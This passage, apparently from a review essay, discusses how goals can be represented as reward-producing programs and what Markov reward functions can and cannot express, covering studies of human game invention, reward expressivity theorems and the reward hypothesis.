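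In all these cases, the agent or child chose from activities that somebody else had prepared. An agent can use learning progress to decide which puzzle to work on next, but not to create new puzzles.

### Goals as programs

*Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how people invent goals. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects until they had thought of a single-player game with a way of keeping score. They described the game in their own words, and could then play and revise it. The researchers collected 98 usable games.

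They translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program has one part that specifies what the player must do and another that turns this into points. It can also include instructions for setting up the room and a condition that ends the game. For throwing a ball into a bin, the program checks that the player holds the ball, then the ball moves without being held, and then it comes to rest in the bin. If each such throw earns 10 points, a player who lands three out of five gets 30.

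This is a richer reward function than "1 for the purple fractal and 0 otherwise". It covers events over time, allows partial success, and contains parts that people can reuse in other games. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of building block in the programs. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 appeared only once. People also used common sense about objects, proposing to throw balls and stack blocks but never to stack balls.

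The researchers then built a model that generates new games. It scores each program $g$ by a weighted sum of 89 features:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

The features $\phi(g)$ include the size of the program, whether it contains redundant conditions, and whether its parts refer to each other. In the preprint of the same title, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) learned the weights $\theta$ by training the model to score each human game higher than 1,024 damaged copies of it. They made each copy by replacing a random part of the game with something grammatical but usually out of place.

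The method then searches for varied games with high scores. It keeps an archive with 2,000 places, each for a different mix of elements such as throwing and stacking. At every step it randomly alters a stored game, sometimes by combining it with another, and keeps the result if its place is empty or holds a lower-scoring game. The search starts from random programs rather than the games people had made, though those games shaped the scoring.

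Another 100 people rated the games without knowing where each came from. Some games were made by people, some were generated games from the same places in the archive as human ones ("matched"), and the rest were generated games from places with no human game ("unmatched"). Matched games did not differ significantly from human games on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Raters found unmatched games less human-like than either, less fun to play and harder to understand.

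The result for matched games is impressive for a model that learned from 98 examples, but human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 places, so nearly all of the archive was unmatched. The researchers also dropped the ten lowest-scoring unmatched games from the analysis, which probably made the remaining ones look better. Raters often disagreed with each other. They read GPT-4's descriptions of both human and generated games, written from the programs, which may have hidden some differences in style. Games with higher model scores also seemed less creative, so the model may have been best at producing typical games.

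The model also doesn't choose goals for itself in Gershman's sense. It has no skills to improve, never plays its games, and searches for games that resemble human ones, whether or not an agent would gain anything from them. A more complete agent might use a generator like this to propose goals, then choose among them by expected prediction error or learning progress. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest adding learning progress or novelty to a game's score.

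### Short programs and compressed rules

A short program resembles the compressed rules in Molinaro and Collins's experiments. "Full figures are goals" replaces a list of pictures, and "any ball that comes to rest in the bin scores a point" replaces an endless list of successful throws. Each brief description assigns rewards to many outcomes, including some the person has never seen.

But the evidence for the two differs. Molinaro and Collins showed that people learned better when a simple rule described the goals. Davidson and colleagues showed that a program can capture the games people describe, but not that people store them as programs. The length of a program also depends on the language the researchers designed, just as the "odd-even" rule was short in one notation and long in another. Davidson and colleagues note that their model leaves out limits on mental resources that might make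 compact goals easier to think of or keep in mind.

In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals for a game in which players launch a ball at various objects. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box it broke. Goals with longer programs tended to have a wider range of possible scores, probably because people used the extra conditions to add bonuses. A longer program may therefore give a player more informative feedback, but it may also be harder to remember. The researchers did not measure how well people remembered the goals or learned from them, so it is unclear which effect matters more.

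### What a reward function can express

Programs can include events over time, but standard RL reward functions usually can't. A *Markov reward function* depends only on the current step (the state, the action and sometimes the next state). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a function can express every task a designer might want an agent to do.

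One way they define a task is to list the acceptable *policies*, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the same total reward and every other policy earns less.

Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and can turn on a red or a blue light in each. The designer wants it to use the same colour in both rooms but doesn't care which. Let $x_R$ and $x_B$ be the total discounted reward from using red or blue in the first room, and $y_R$ and $y_B$ the same for the second. The two acceptable policies together earn

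$$(x_R + y_R) + (x_B + y_B)$$

and the two unacceptable ones, red then blue and blue then red, together earn

$$(x_R + y_B) + (x_B + y_R)$$

These sums are equal whatever the rewards are, so the two acceptable policies can't each be worth more than either unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues prove this for the reverse example, in which the agent has to take a different action in each state, and mention "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another impossible task.

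Such tasks are not rare. When Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, Markov rewards nearly always failed to express some of the sets. The share of sets that Markov rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists.

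The problem disappears if the designer picks one colour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for following a particular policy and −1 for departing from it is always enough. The problem also disappears if the agent can remember the last colour it used, because the reward can then depend on whether the new colour matches. *Reward machines* provide this memory by tracking which stage of a task the agent has reached. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that they can express the two-room task in its mirror-image form. Davidson and colleagues use a similar device to run their game programs.

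Remembering one colour takes a computer almost no memory. A person with this goal would have to remember the last colour as well as the rule, so a goal that needs a richer reward function may also take up more working memory, though none of these studies tested this.

### When rewards are enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward function can represent the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions.

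Four of these conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must like A at least as much as C. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. And if it ranks B between A and C, it must consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.

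The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues introduce, concerns time. If the same experience $t$ comes before two different futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse which is better. Together, the conditions mean that the utility $u$ of a history satisfies

$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

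The two-room task violates the fifth condition because the earlier step changes which future the designer prefers. After a red light, the designer prefers a future that starts with red, and after a blue light, one that starts with blue.

Other goals break different conditions. A taxi company might want its cars to be as fast as possible while keeping average energy use below a limit. A fast plan that exceeds the limit is unacceptable on its own but may become acceptable when mixed with one that uses less energy. The company's preference between two plans can therefore change when it mixes each with the same third plan, which the apple-and-banana condition rules out.

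Bowling and colleagues don't claim that people's preferences meet these conditions, and they acknowledge the large body of research in which people's choices violate the standard ones. They reply that people's goals are a separate matter from their behaviour. That defence is harder to use in psychology, where researchers mostly have to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

### The form and the meaning of a goal

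Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals with sentences. On their reading, a reward function is the form of a goal, and its meaning is the way it ranks policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward would leave the ranking the same. The earlier results then show which meanings a particular form can express. (Abel and Ho state the 2021 theorem too strongly when they say that every finite environment has a task that Markov rewards can't express. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action would always work.)

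Changing a goal's form can accidentally change its meaning. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner training for a marathon who also sets herself the goal of beating the previous day's time. If only improvements count, she could earn endless reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. If slowing down loses her as much reward as speeding up gains, the cycle adds no reward, and her best plan is the same as before she added the goal.

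Two goals can also have nearly the same meaning but differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho suggest that "cook at home more" may be a better starting point for planning than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Similarly, for the coloured shapes, the compressed rule "full" and a list of the four full figures have the same meaning in this sense and differ only in form. Abel and Ho leave open how much such differences limit the goals that people can use.
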